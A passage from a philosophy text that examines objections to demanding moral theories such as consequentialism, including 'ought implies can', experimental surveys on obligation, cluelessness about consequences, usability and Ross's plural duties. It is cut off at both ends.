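The teacher might also object that she cannot give away 1,100 pounds a month. Whenever she sits down to fill in the form, she finds a reason to leave it until next month, and she doubts that this will ever change. If she is right, this seems a much stronger objection than the size of the sum, because most philosophers accept that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, a principle known as "ought implies can". Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, state it as the claim that, for every agent and every act, if the agent ought to do the act, then the agent can do it. They think it is false, but they name Kant, Sidgwick, G. E. Moore and Derek Parfit among the many who have accepted it.

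The principle implies that if an agent cannot do an act, she has no duty to do it, so a theory that gives her the duty is mistaken. On this argument, consequentialism is false because it requires the teacher to give 1,100 pounds and she cannot. The argument does not depend on how large a sacrifice morality may require, and would work just as well if the sacrifice were tiny. But it works only if the teacher "cannot" give the money in the same sense of "can" that the principle uses.

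### Senses of "can"

Some acts are logically impossible. Nobody can be in London and not in London at the same time, and a theory that required it would contradict itself. Other acts are physically impossible for a particular person, as lifting a car is for almost everyone. A lifeguard who is in another town has the strength and skill to save a swimmer but lacks the opportunity. Some people have all three but cannot make themselves act, perhaps because of a phobia or because they care too little.

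*Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* starts from Ishtiyaque Haji's moderate version of the principle, on which a person ought to do something only if she has the opportunity, is physically and psychologically able to do it, and has some control over whether it gets done. Haji adds that ability may also require know-how and motivation. Adding requirements to "can" makes it easier to refute a moral theory for demanding what people cannot do, but it also makes the principle less plausible. For example, if ability requires motivation, a man who cares nothing for strangers cannot help them and so has no obligation to.

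Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, proposes a narrower test than bare possibility. A person can do something if she would tend to succeed, supposing that she tried and did not give up. Drawing the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack at the first attempt is possible, but nobody has the ability to do it, because trying hard makes no difference. A man so uncaring that he is certain never to help his neighbour may still be able to help her, because he would succeed if he tried.

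The teacher could complete the form in ten minutes if she kept at it, so by Estlund's test she can give the money, even though she finds it hard and may never do it. "Ought implies can" therefore doesn't exempt her from a duty to give.

### What people cannot bring themselves to do

Estlund accepts "ought implies can" for the sake of argument and asks whether a weaker kind of incapacity might also cancel a duty. His example is Bill, a selfish man who dumps his household rubbish by the roadside. Bill has no phobia or compulsion. He wishes he had more willpower, but he cannot bring himself to wrap the rubbish and put it out for collection. Hardly anyone would conclude that Bill may therefore go on dumping it.

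Now suppose that Nina stands behind Bill with the same plea, Kim stands behind Nina, and the line continues until it includes every human being. Estlund says we should give each of them the answer we gave Bill, because Nina's case does not depend on who else is in the line. So even if this kind of selfishness is part of human nature, it does not cancel any duties. Otherwise we could also argue that because people are cruel by nature, any requirement to be less cruel is mistaken.

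Estlund is answering a familiar objection to egalitarian political theories, that people don't behave as the theories require and never will. He discusses, among others, the theory of Joseph Carens, who imagined a society in which taxes make everyone's income equal, yet everyone still works to earn as much as possible before tax. Most defenders of such schemes reply that people might change, but Estlund replies that a society may be unjust precisely because its members can't bring themselves to do what justice requires.

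David Wiens challenged the step from "she cannot bring herself to do it" to "she can still do it", and Estlund defended it in *Reply to Wiens* (2015). The step is odd because Estlund's test for whether she can do it is whether she would succeed if she tried and did not give up, and we doubt her ability to keep trying. By this test, a woman with a severe fear of heights can cross a bridge, since she would reach the far side if she kept walking. Estlund sets phobias and addictions aside and allows that some of them may cancel a duty. But if they do, either his test counts too many people as able or something other than inability cancels the duty.

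The difference between Bill and the woman on the bridge seems to be moral. Bill's incapacity, unlike hers, consists in caring too little about his neighbours. This may be an untidy result for a definition of ability, but it fits Estlund's main claim, because we would then have to judge an incapacity morally before we knew whether it released anyone from a duty. Nicholas Southwood thinks that the argument against appeals to human nature fails as it stands, but that its failure gives Estlund resources to resist them in a different way.

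### Permission and excuse

Even if difficulty never amounts to inability, it might still limit what morality requires. McElwee counts it separately from cost. Suppose a woman can save a stranger's life by losing a little finger under a perfect anaesthetic. In one version, she has to cut it off herself. In the other, a surgeon removes it, and she also gets a headache as unpleasant as the distress of cutting it off herself would have been. She loses the same amount in both, but most people would find the first requirement much harder to meet, and many would call it more demanding.

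McElwee uses difficulty to explain why people are permitted to favour themselves over others and their loved ones over strangers. On his view, difficulty can make it permissible not to do what would otherwise be a duty. On a rival view, difficulty only excuses, so an agent who fails to do her duty because it is difficult still acts wrongly but deserves less blame, or none.

Estlund illustrates excuse with the Skywalk, a glass-bottomed platform about four thousand feet above the river in the Grand Canyon. Suppose someone could save several lives only by crossing a glass bridge that high, and terror stops him. Estlund thinks the terror reduces the blame but does not remove the duty. He argues that people still have reason to care about a duty they can neglect without blame, because the fear excuses only a person who did care. If the man was indifferent to the people on the other side, his fear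 of heights is not what kept him from saving them. Nor would it excuse him if he could have crossed for a cat, or if he could have crossed only for people of his own race.

The two views differ on a father who can pull either his daughter or two strangers out of a river. Under an impartial theory, he should save the strangers, but he saves his daughter. If difficulty makes favouring her permissible, he has done nothing wrong, but if it only excuses him, he has done wrong and we should not hold it against him. Estlund leaves a similar question open about the proposal in Plato's *Republic* that parents hand over their infants for the community to raise. He says that the parental bond might excuse a refusal even if it did not justify one.

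One way to choose between these verdicts is to ask what the father should think afterwards. The man at the bridge may well say he should have crossed, and wish he had been braver. If the father is in the same position, he should wish he had managed to leave his daughter, and he owes the strangers' families something like an apology. Most of us would be disturbed to hear a father say this, which suggests we think he was permitted to save her.

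Either the difficulty of letting his daughter die or the harm her death would do him could explain why the father may save her instead of the two strangers. To separate these explanations, suppose he is drowning too and has just enough strength to push a float towards her or towards the strangers. He will not live to grieve, so he has little well-being left to lose, yet it still seems that he may push the float towards her. This supports McElwee's view, since the difficulty remains when most of the harm to the father is removed.

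But suppose a father cares little for his daughter and could leave her without much effort. If the difficulty gave the first father his permission, the second father lacks it and must save the strangers. This seems wrong. His coldness does not weaken her claim on him, and many people would say that he ought to save her. McElwee could answer that the permission depends on how hard people generally find an act, as his account of blame already does. The cold father would then keep his permission, but in a town where almost everyone found it very hard to save two foreigners rather than one neighbour, people would also be permitted to save the neighbour. To exclude the town, McElwee would have to count only difficulties that come from decent motives, and the permission would then seem to depend more on the decency of the motive than on the difficulty.

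The father's permission more plausibly rests on what he owes his daughter. A strict utilitarian will deny that he has any permission and say we are merely reluctant to condemn a man for loving his child. The case does not refute her, but she need not suppose that difficulty changes what is right.

If the teacher's struggle to fill in the form makes it permissible not to give, she may leave matters as they are. If it only excuses her, she still has a duty to give, and she has a reason to ask the payroll office to start the deductions for her.

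### Surveys about impossible duties

Philosophers often treat "ought implies can" as part of what everyone means by "ought". Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, tested this in eight online experiments with people living in the United States, using about 40 people for each version of a story. In the first, 80 people read about Walter, who promises to pick up Brown from the airport. On the day, either a serious car accident or clinical depression leaves Walter unable to go. Participants chose one of four statements about whether he was obligated to pick Brown up and whether he was able to. In the accident version, 80 per cent chose "obligated but unable", as did 88 per cent in the depression version.

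Later experiments produced similar results. When a girl was drowning and the only person nearby had had paralysed legs since birth, 95 per cent said that he ought to save her but could not. The figure was the same when no human could have swum fast enough. But when people were asked whether Walter was blameworthy after his accident, 97 per cent chose "not blameworthy and unable". Buckwalter and Turri suggest that ordinary people may accept "blame implies can", and that philosophers may have mistaken this for a principle about duty.

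Most people distinguish between what someone cannot do and what he finds hard, but they may draw the line in the wrong place when they cannot see the injury. Everyone agreed that the accident left Walter "literally unable" to go, but only 32 per cent said the same of depression, even though the story had told them he was psychologically unable. They also blamed him more for not going when he was depressed (4.5 on a seven-point scale) than after the accident (2.0). In the University of Waterloo's *People attribute moral obligation and blame, regardless of ability*, Turri says that people may assume one can just get over depression in a way one cannot get over a broken leg.

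Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that the wording had produced the main result. Walter takes on an obligation early in the story and later becomes unable to meet it, so "obligated but unable" fairly summarises the whole story, even for someone who thinks the accident ended the obligation. They gave the accident story to 123 people in three groups. With the original statements, 88 per cent chose "obligated but unable". With the two halves reversed, 47.5 per cent did. When the statements read "obligated, even if he is not able" and "not obligated, because he is not able", only 5 per cent chose the first. In a second study, they asked people who had chosen "obligated but unable" whether they meant that Walter was still obligated after the accident, and 23 of 31 said no.

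They then retold four of the stories with small changes, asked whether the person was still obligated "under these circumstances", and offered only two answers. The table compares the results.

| Story | Buckwalter and Turri: "obligated but unable" | Kurthy and colleagues: "still obligated" |
|---|---|---|
| Walter's promise, after the accident | 80% | 1% (of 127 people) |
| A paralysed safety worker and broken glass in a playground | 88% for "duty", 98% for "ought" | 14% (of 86) |
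| A lifeguard who can reach only one of two swimmers | 93% | 21% (of 42) |
| A drowning girl and a suddenly paralysed bystander | 88% | 27% (of 41) |

For half of the people who read about the playground, Kurthy and colleagues left out the words "because" and "even if", which might have pushed people towards the second set of answers. This made almost no difference. Their criticism is convincing for Walter's promise, but less complete for the man paralysed from birth, whom they did not include, because he could never have saved the girl. Some of the people who answered "still obligated" had also misread the stories, for instance by supposing that the bystander was paralysed by fear and could pull himself together. But at least one wrote that the obligation remained even if the bystander could not move.

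*Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions* (Chituc, Henne and colleagues, 2016) tests a different kind of case, in which someone can no longer do what he promised. Adams promises to meet a friend for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version he sets off at 11.30 and his car breaks down. In the other he decides he would rather not go and stays at home until 11.45. Participants read both versions and rated, on a scale from −50 to 50, whether at 11.45 Adams still ought to meet his friend at noon. After the breakdown, 68 per cent disagreed that he ought to. When he had stayed at home on purpose, 60 per cent agreed. In a follow-up experiment, people's "ought" judgments correlated with their judgments of blame but not significantly with their judgments of ability.

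Henne and colleagues present these results as agreeing with Buckwalter and Turri's, but the two sets of results conflict on cases where the agent is not to blame for being unable to act. Most people released Adams from his promise when his car broke down, as Kurthy and colleagues would expect. The stronger evidence against the principle that "ought" implies "can" is the version in which Adams makes himself unable to go. Even there, a defender of the principle can say that Adams broke his promise at 11.30, when he could still have left, and that by 11.45 he owes his friend a phone call and an apology. People who say that he still ought to be there at noon may be criticising him for not leaving in time.

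*How "ought" exceeds but implies "can"* (Turri, 2017) offers a way to reconcile some of the answers. Turri thinks people use "ought" both to describe responsibilities and to encourage one another to fulfil them. In his view, only the encouragement depends on ability, because there is no point in urging someone to do what they cannot. Two behavioural experiments supported this theory.

Surveys can provide evidence about the principle that "ought" implies "can" if the principle is true because of what "ought" means. Henne and colleagues compare it with the claim that all bachelors are male. If most competent speakers called someone a bachelor while knowing that she was not male, we would doubt that the word meant what we thought. Similarly, if most people say that Adams ought to do what they know he cannot, the meaning of "ought" probably does not include "can". The present evidence gives reason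 for only some doubt about the principle, since people's answers change so much with the wording and the story.

Other defences of the principle do not rely on the meaning of "ought". *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (2024) discusses R. M. Hare's argument, which starts from the fact that nobody can rationally deliberate about doing the impossible. If moral judgments are meant to guide deliberation, a duty to do the impossible would have no use. Henne and colleagues concede that the survey evidence may not refute arguments like this, but they think such arguments fail for other reasons. A majority could also be wrong about duties, as it could be about Joe's kidney. Neither result helps the teacher, because she is able to fill in the form.

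### A morality for human beings

People often say that a moral theory for human beings must give prescriptions that human beings can follow. If "can follow" means that people would succeed if they tried and kept trying, this requirement is just "ought implies can", which very demanding theories may satisfy. If it means that people will generally bring themselves to comply, then how good Bill and everyone behind him have to be depends partly on what they are willing to do. Estlund answers that a standard is for humans when it applies to them, even if they always fall short of it.

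People's likely failures matter to what we should advise them to do. Estlund borrows the case of Professor Procrastinate from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The professor has a duty to accept and write a book review, but if he accepts, he will never write it. Many philosophers conclude that he ought to decline. Estlund points out that this would not cancel his larger duty to accept the review and write it, which he is able to do. Similarly, if the teacher is sure to abandon a large monthly pledge after a charity has hired staff because of it, she should perhaps pledge less, but it could still be true that she ought to pledge the full amount and keep paying.

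A theory therefore has to fit what people would achieve if they tried, and advice also has to fit what they are likely to do. But consequentialism may require some things that people would not achieve even if they tried. The teacher can give 1,100 pounds if she tries and does not give up, but however hard she tries, she may be no more able to pick out the gift that will do the most good than to draw the jack of hearts.

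## Theories that are too hard to apply

The teacher could easily make the gift that would do the most good. It may be a two-minute transfer of 1,100 pounds to a particular charity, but she does not know which one. Telling her to make the best gift therefore seems useless, and many philosophers treat such useless instructions as a reason to reject a theory. They think the purpose of a moral theory is to guide action, which it cannot do if nobody can apply it.

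Holly Smith, who has examined this objection in detail, quotes a classic statement of it in *Using Moral Principles to Guide Decisions*. James Hudson complained in 1989 that utilitarianism specifies what people should do but "gives this information in a practically unusable way", because no one can be confident which act would produce the most good over the very long run. Smith points out that duty-based theories have the same problem. A man who must not lie may be unable to find out whether what he is about to say is true, and a judge who must not punish the innocent may be mistaken about who is guilty. Hardly any theory could meet a requirement that everyone be able to use it on every occasion.

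### The standard and the method

Consequentialists usually answer that the objection rests on confusing a criterion of rightness, which states what makes acts right or wrong, with a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. Eugene Bales drew the distinction in a 1971 paper, and Peter Railton and Derek Parfit developed it in works published in 1984. In chess, for comparison, the aim is checkmate, but a beginner who tries to calculate a path to checkmate from the opening move will lose to one who brings out her pieces and protects her king. Railton similarly thought that someone who cares about her friends for their own sake may do more good than someone who works out the benefits before each visit, so a consequentialist has reason to be the first sort of person.

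Suppose a relief coordinator has to decide where to send water after a flood. If she calculates everything, she will find a plan that does 100 units of good, but people will go without water while she works, which does 30 units of harm and leaves a net good of 70. If she follows a rule of thumb, such as supplying the largest town without water first, she does 85 units of good at once. Anyone who cares only about outcomes should want her to follow the rule. Calculating would be better only if the delay did less than 15 units of harm.

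The criterion still implies that she acted wrongly, even though she used the best method she had. She could have ordered the better plan immediately if she had happened to think of it, and in the standard form of consequentialism only that act was right. Parfit used the phrase "blameless wrongdoing" for a related case, wrong acts that come from the motives it is best to have. The verdict sounds harsh, but it is not contradictory. We say something similar about a doctor who prescribes what the evidence favours and later learns that another drug would have cured the patient.

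The reply assumes that the coordinator has some reason to think following the rule is better than calculating. If she knows as little about methods as she does about acts, the distinction only replaces the problem of choosing an act with the problem of choosing a method.

### Effects nobody can foresee

In an influential 2000 paper, James Lenman argued that consequentialism cannot guide us because we know almost nothing about most of the consequences of our actions. Greaves's *Cluelessness* illustrates the problem with someone who pauses to help an old woman across the road. The pause changes, by a few seconds, when each of them reaches every later point on the way home, which changes whom they delay or meet. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and even a tiny delay will almost certainly mean a different child, who will do different things all her life and affect others in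 turn. The benefit of helping one person across a road is very small compared with these effects.

Greaves rejects the ideas that distant effects fade away or cancel out. The number of people whose existence depends on the pause grows with each generation, and independent effects do not cancel exactly. Suppose the coordinator's choice between the rule and the calculation makes 10,000 later differences, each equally likely to add or remove one unit of good. The typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of differences, so it will be around 100, far more than the rule's lead of 15. The probability that the rule has the better outcome is then about 56 per cent. With a million later differences, it is below 51 per cent.

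For cases like these, Greaves recommends going by expected value. Helping the old woman could lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but refusing to help her could just as plausibly do so. If we give both possibilities the same probability, they don't affect the difference in expected value. The coordinator's rule keeps its expected lead of 15, however many later effects there are.

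Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, under which we assign equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle can lead to contradictions. If someone takes a book from a shelf and we know nothing about the colours of the covers, the principle seems to give red a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not, but also a much smaller probability, because red is one colour among many. Greaves replies that only an unrestricted version has this fault. We all rely on some version when we toss a coin or trust a medical trial, and the two stories about the old woman match so exactly that we may rely on it there too.

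She thinks the serious cases are those in which we have reasons on both sides and no idea how to weigh them. Charity evaluators recommend the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, largely because the nets prevent the deaths of children under five. But saving children also affects population size, and there are reasonable arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Foreign money for health services might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide them. These considerations do not mirror one another, so it would be arbitrary to give them equal probabilities. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between the two kinds of case fails. The distinction is certainly not sharp, since helping the old woman might encourage onlookers to help other people, and that reason has no mirror image either.

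Greaves explores the idea that in such cases a rational person has a set of probability functions instead of one. Suppose that giving to the bednet charity is 40 units better than not giving on some of these functions, and 20 units worse on others. Two possible rules for which acts are permissible give the teacher little help in deciding. If the rule permits any act that no alternative beats on every function, she may either give or not give. Under a stricter rule, which permits an act only if no alternative beats it on any function, she may do neither.

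This weakens the standard reply, because a rule such as giving to whichever charity saves the most lives per pound is open to all the same doubts about what saving lives leads to. In *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), Burch-Brown answers Lenman on statistical grounds, arguing that we have good reason to think certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. That seems true of keeping promises or treating infections. However, our evidence about a pattern covers only effects that people have been able to observe, so it is a better guide to the next few decades than to the far future.

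Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that the problem should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles people who believe in a world outside their minds. He is right that our ignorance of consequences does not show that something else makes acts right. But nobody needs a theory of the external world to choose a charity, so the comparison defends consequentialism as a criterion of rightness without giving the teacher a method for choosing. Greaves notes that any plausible moral theory faces her difficulty, because it gives consequences some weight.

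### Deciding how to decide

By Smith's definition, a person can use a principle only if she believes, of a particular act she thinks she could do, that it has the feature the principle requires, and would derive a prescription from that belief if she wanted to apply the principle. The teacher has no such belief about any of her possible gifts. Being able to derive some instruction from a principle cannot be enough to make it usable, because, as Bales noticed, someone with no idea what her acts will lead to can still derive the instruction to perform the act that would maximize utility.

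The belief need not be true. A husband who gives his wife a card because he thinks it is their anniversary has used his rule about anniversary cards, even if the anniversary is next week. Smith calls this ability "narrow" and reserves the "broad" sense for people whose beliefs are correct. In *Making Morality Work*, a review of Smith's book of the same name, Graham (2019) explains that Smith does not hold ordinary error against a theory, because no plausible theory could protect people from it and people who make honest mistakes can still live blameless lives if we excuse them. Ignorance and uncertainty trouble Smith more, because someone who is unsure which act has the required feature cannot use the principle even in the narrow sense.

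Smith's solution keeps the criterion of rightness and adds a ranked list of guides. The criterion comes first, followed by a guide based on expected value. A lower guide might be to do what your predecessor in office did in similar circumstances (her example), and the last guide permits everything. An agent should follow the highest guide she can use.

But an agent who cannot tell which act is best may also be unsure how to rank the guides. Smith therefore adds precepts for ranking the guides, then maxims for ranking the precepts, and so on without end. The agent gets her answer at whatever level her uncertainty stops. Graham suspects that for many people it never stops, since we tend to become less sure as questions become more abstract, and Smith concedes that her theory cannot help someone who is uncertain at every level. An adviser cannot simply refuse to go up another level. In an example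 from The Philosophers' Magazine's *Should You Look Before You Leap*, Tim recommends a rule to people who are unsure which view of morality is right. If someone is also unsure about Tim's rule, it would be odd for him just to repeat it, because he offered the rule in response to her uncertainty.

In practice the flood coordinator can end the regress by acting. If she loses 5 units to delay while working out whether to calculate, and then follows the rule, she gets 80 instead of 85. Each further inquiry lowers the total again, so by the criterion she should stop early. She can't use the criterion to work out exactly when to stop, but people seldom need to know, because they mostly follow habits they never chose. The regress is a serious problem for a theory meant to guide every agent on every occasion, but a much less serious one for a theory meant only to define what is right.

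Graham would give up the promise. He imagines knowing only that pressing a button has a 50 per cent chance of doing more good than not pressing it, and a 50 per cent chance of doing nothing. He thinks he can surely use utilitarianism to decide to press it, but Smith's definition implies that he cannot, because he is not certain what the button will do.

His example is convincing partly because pressing the button cannot do any harm. Frank Jackson described a harder case, in which a doctor has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. One will relieve it, another will cure it completely, and the third will kill him, but she cannot tell the last two apart. She should obviously give the first drug, yet she is certain that this is not the best act. Applying the criterion directly would mean gambling with the patient's life. She needs a separate guide, such as expected value, and the standard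 reply allows her one.

Clarke-Doane (2021) argues in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism* that even agents who know all the normative facts cannot use any moral theory in the sense that matters most for action, because knowing a theory never settles what to do. If he is right, being unusable in this sense cannot count against one theory more than another.

### Ignorance and obligation

Under the standard reply, the teacher can have a duty to make the best gift even though she cannot tell which gift is best. Scheall and Crutchfield (2020), in *The Priority of the Epistemic*, would deny that she has this duty, because they think ignorance removes options before moral deliberation starts. They define the epistemic burden of a goal as everything a person would still have to learn, including how to do things, to achieve the goal deliberately and not by luck.

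They argue for this partly from introspection. Someone deciding how to travel does not consider teleportation, and a driver who knows nothing about engines does not seriously consider repairing the car herself. What we know seems to limit which options we consider. They also argue from the principle that "ought implies can". With enough luck almost anyone can do almost anything, so the principle is useful only if "can" means "can deliberately", which they take to mean "knows enough to". On this reading, the teacher cannot make the best gift and so has no duty to make it.

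Their 2025 paper, *The misplaced, if not erroneous, nature of many obligation attributions*, explains what this implies for the duties we assign to one another. If a person is wholly ignorant of how to do something, it is an error to say without qualification that she ought to do it. A girl who scolds her infant brother for not sharing makes this error, because he knows neither what sharing is nor how to do it. If a person is partly ignorant, the claim is misplaced to the extent that she would need luck to succeed. A doctor who must act in the interests of an unconscious patient, without knowing what those interests are, cannot do so on purpose, however conscientious she is. She can still have a conditional duty to serve them as far as her knowledge allows. Scheall and Crutchfield would likewise amend Singer's principle to require people to prevent bad things only as far as they know enough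 to do so.

Scheall and Crutchfield argue that whether someone ought to have known better depends on whether she could have found out deliberately. In Sanford Goldberg's example, a social worker with more than 150 clients does not realise that one child is in danger. Goldberg thinks she should have known. Scheall and Crutchfield disagree, because she could have found out only by happening to pick the right file, and they think any failure was the government's. This seems fair to the social worker, but it does not help the teacher much, since she can deliberately read what charity evaluators publish.

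The argument from introspection is weak. A man may not think of an act because he is callous, and nobody thinks this cancels his duty. Scheall and Crutchfield also acknowledge that people lose options because of how they judge their own ignorance, not because of the ignorance itself. Suppose a man beside Singer's pond wrongly believes the water is too deep for him, so saving the child does not strike him as an option. The first argument implies that he has no duty to save the child, but the second implies that he may well have one, because he knows how to wade and would succeed if he tried.

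The second argument relies on Scheall and Crutchfield's very broad use of "knowledge", which includes talents, capacities and abilities. On this usage, a swimmer who has just lost the use of his legs lacks knowledge, although most of us would say he knows how to swim but can't. If every inability counts as ignorance, saying that ignorance limits our duties adds little to "ought implies can". It is also unclear how much luck they can allow. Someone who posts a cheque to pay a debt depends on the postal service, yet she still seems to have a duty to pay. They can reply that she knows the post is reliable, but then she can do something deliberately while still relying a little on luck, and they need to explain how much luck is too much.

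A consequentialist could accept this conclusion and give up fairly little. She would have to replace the claim that the teacher must make whichever gift is in fact the best with the claim that the teacher must do as much good as she knows how to do. That is a real change to the criterion, but the teacher would probably still have to give away her 1,100 pounds.

### A morality people should not believe

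If consequentialism can recommend that people not calculate consequences, it may also recommend that they not believe the theory. Suppose doctors judge 100 times that it would be best to reveal a patient's secret. They are right 20 times, gaining 10 units of good each time, and wrong 80 times, losing 5 each time. If they always followed their judgment, they would gain 200 units and lose 400, so it would be better for them to believe that revealing secrets is simply wrong. But a doctor with exceptional judgment could do more good by revealing secrets in only the 20 cases, as long as nobody found out and copied her.

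Henry Sidgwick accepted this kind of result in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought that utilitarians might rightly do in secret what it would be wrong to do or recommend openly, and that they should keep this opinion fairly secret too. Bernard Williams called the view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it suits an elite who rule others by a morality they do not share. Sobel mentions a version without an elite, in which the standard that faults Tubman also forbids anyone to fault her, even in thought.

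Parfit argued that a moral theory could be true even if it told everyone to believe a different one. He imagined that Satan rules the universe and makes belief in the true theory have bad effects. This would not change which theory was true. The argument is persuasive if moral truths are independent of what people do with them. Someone who thinks people construct morality in order to live together will reply that people cannot live by a code they are not allowed to know. John Rawls, for instance, required principles of justice to be ones everyone could publicly acknowledge.

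Consequentialists have reasons of their own to be wary of secrecy. The doctors in the example always think they have judged correctly, but they are wrong four times out of five, so a doctor needs very good evidence before she treats herself as an exception. And if everyone stopped believing the theory, nobody would watch for rules that no longer did any good.

### Too much to think through

Some theories would be hard to apply even for a person who had all the facts. Delon gives an example from animal ethics. Utilitarians count suffering whatever its cause, so in principle they should want to reduce wild animals' suffering from predators, disease and accidents. Singer avoids this conclusion by saying that we know too little about nature to intervene without doing more harm than good. Delon observes that this ignorance gives utilitarians an indirect reason to study ecology and animal welfare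 until they can intervene safely.

Even agents who have finished studying may still be unable to process all the information they have. For example, the warden of a nature reserve with 20 species can protect, reduce or leave alone each one, which gives him about 3.5 billion possible policies. He cannot consider the species separately, because they eat one another and compete for food. If he had an accurate table of the suffering under every policy, in no particular order, and read one line a second without sleeping, he would need about 110 years to finish it.

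By Smith's definition the warden is no better off than the teacher, since he too has no belief about which option is best. But his burden is cognitive rather than epistemic, so he needs a method that uses fewer of the facts he has, whereas she needs more facts. In five minutes he can read 300 lines at random and adopt the best policy among them, which gives him about a 95 per cent chance of getting one of the top 1 per cent. The distinction between a criterion and a decision procedure is particularly useful in his case, because he can know roughly how good his shortcut is.

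Delon is more concerned with implications that people cannot take seriously. We may be unable to see suffering in the wild as the same kind of thing as the suffering of an individual we could help. He cites research by Petrinovich and colleagues, in which most people would not divert a trolley towards one man to save the last five gorillas on Earth. He also cites Bastian and colleagues, who found that people who are about to eat meat tend to deny that the animals they eat have minds.

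Even when people find a theory's implications very hard to accept, Delon does not conclude that the theory is false. He compares their reactions to an optical illusion, which can persist after we know it is an illusion. He recommends using our knowledge of human psychology to present a theory in a form that more people can adopt. For example, hearing how animals resemble humans makes people more inclined to extend moral concern to animals, but hearing how humans resemble animals has the opposite effect.

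This differs from Sidgwick's secrecy because it is meant to help people accept the theory, not to hide it from them. It could still mislead them. Delon does not think that animals matter because they resemble us, but someone persuaded by the resemblance may think so and then care too little about an octopus. He also says that moral principles themselves, and not just their presentation, should be adjusted to our psychology so that they are not too mentally demanding. If we rewrite a principle because people cannot grasp it, we change what is right according to that principle, and the comparison with an optical illusion gives us no reason to do that.

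## Whether morality is complicated in itself

A moral principle can be short and still be too hard for anyone to apply. The warden of the nature reserve is trying to choose the policy under which animals suffer least, but he cannot work through 3.5 billion policies. Morality might also be complicated in itself. What is right might depend on so many things, in so many combinations, that a full statement of it would fill a library, and even a tireless agent who knew all the facts would need that statement to work out what to do. Consequentialism, like any other theory that fits on a page, would then be too simple to be true.

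People who call morality complicated can mean different things. Some mean that there are several basic duties or values instead of one. Others mean that morality is not codifiable, so that no finite set of principles settles what is right in every case. Still others mean that a complete set of principles exists but is very long. These claims are largely independent, since having several basic duties doesn't require a long set of principles, and a very long set is still finite.

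### Several duties instead of one

The best-known argument for several duties is in Ross (1930), *What Makes Right Acts Right*. Ross imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but can prevent a serious accident only by breaking the promise. He should obviously prevent the accident. A utilitarian will say this is because preventing it does more good. Ross thinks he has one duty to keep promises and another to relieve distress, and that the second is more pressing here. To separate the two explanations, he supposes that keeping a promise and helping a stranger would do exactly the same amount of good. A utilitarian would have no reason to prefer either, but Ross would not hesitate to keep the promise.

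Utilitarians answer that the two acts are not really equal, because breaking a promise does extra harm by weakening people's trust in one another. The encyclopedia entry *ROSS, William David (1877-1971)* gives Ross's reply, which is to adjust the case so that this harm is already counted. Suppose that, with everything included, keeping the promise does 100 units of good and breaking it does 101. Utilitarianism then requires breaking the promise, but most people think only a much greater benefit would justify that. A utilitarian can still say that our reluctance is a useful habit, since in real life nobody can detect a difference of one unit. That might explain the reluctance, but the promise seems no less binding when we are told about the extra unit.

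Ross called such duties "prima facie". A prima facie duty is a feature that counts in favour of an act and would make it a duty if nothing else mattered. He listed duties of fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not harming others. Critics complained that this was a mere heap. McNaughton (1996), in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, points out that Ross then shortened the list. Giving people what they deserve and improving oneself are both ways of doing good, so justice and self-improvement fall under beneficence, which leaves five duties. McNaughton adds that Euclid's geometry has five axioms, and we do not call it unsystematic for needing more than one.

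Ross could also explain familiar rules that are not on his list, such as the rule against lying. A lie usually harms somebody, and it breaks the implicit promise to say what you think, which people make when they enter a conversation. Players have to lie in the card game Cheat, but their lies harm nobody and break no such promise. McNaughton infers that, on Ross's account, there is nothing wrong with those lies. Ross does not have to add a separate exception for the game, because it follows from his explanation of why other lies are wrong.

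A morality with five basic duties is therefore still short. The difficulty comes when the duties conflict. Ross thought that the duty not to harm people is generally weightier than the duty to help them, but he denied that any rule settles every conflict. He compared judging an act to judging a poem. We can see that a poem is beautiful in some respects and not in others, but we never deduce from these how beautiful the whole poem is. So Ross defended principles about duties but was sceptical of principles for reaching final verdicts on what to do.

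### How exceptions multiply

Ross's promise needed only one exception. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, describes a case that needs more. We hear that someone broke a promise to a friend, and we think she did wrong. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we decide that she did right. Then we learn that many more people died because she broke it, and we return to our first opinion. More complications are easy to add. The friend may have obtained the promise by lying, released her from it, or died since, or she may have promised to do something wicked.

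A full principle about promises would have to deal with all of these, and its length would depend on how the facts combine. Suppose ten facts can matter, each either present or absent. That makes 1,024 kinds of case. If each fact always counts for the same amount, ten numbers are enough to decide every case. If the facts also strengthen or weaken one another in pairs, we need another 45 numbers, one for each pair. If they combine in no regular way, we need a separate verdict for each kind of case.

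| How the facts combine | Entries needed for ten facts | Entries needed for twenty facts |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a fixed weight | 10 | 20 |
| They also affect one another in pairs | 55 | 210 |
| They follow no pattern | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

If infinitely many facts can matter morally and they follow no pattern, no finite statement can capture morality. But many exceptions to moral rules do not by themselves show that a full statement of morality must be long, because a few considerations, weighed in a regular way, can produce hundreds of exceptions.

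Almost everyone in this debate agrees that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. So a list of every possible case and its verdict would be correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), neither side counts such a list as a set of moral principles, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing.

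### Reasons that seem to change direction

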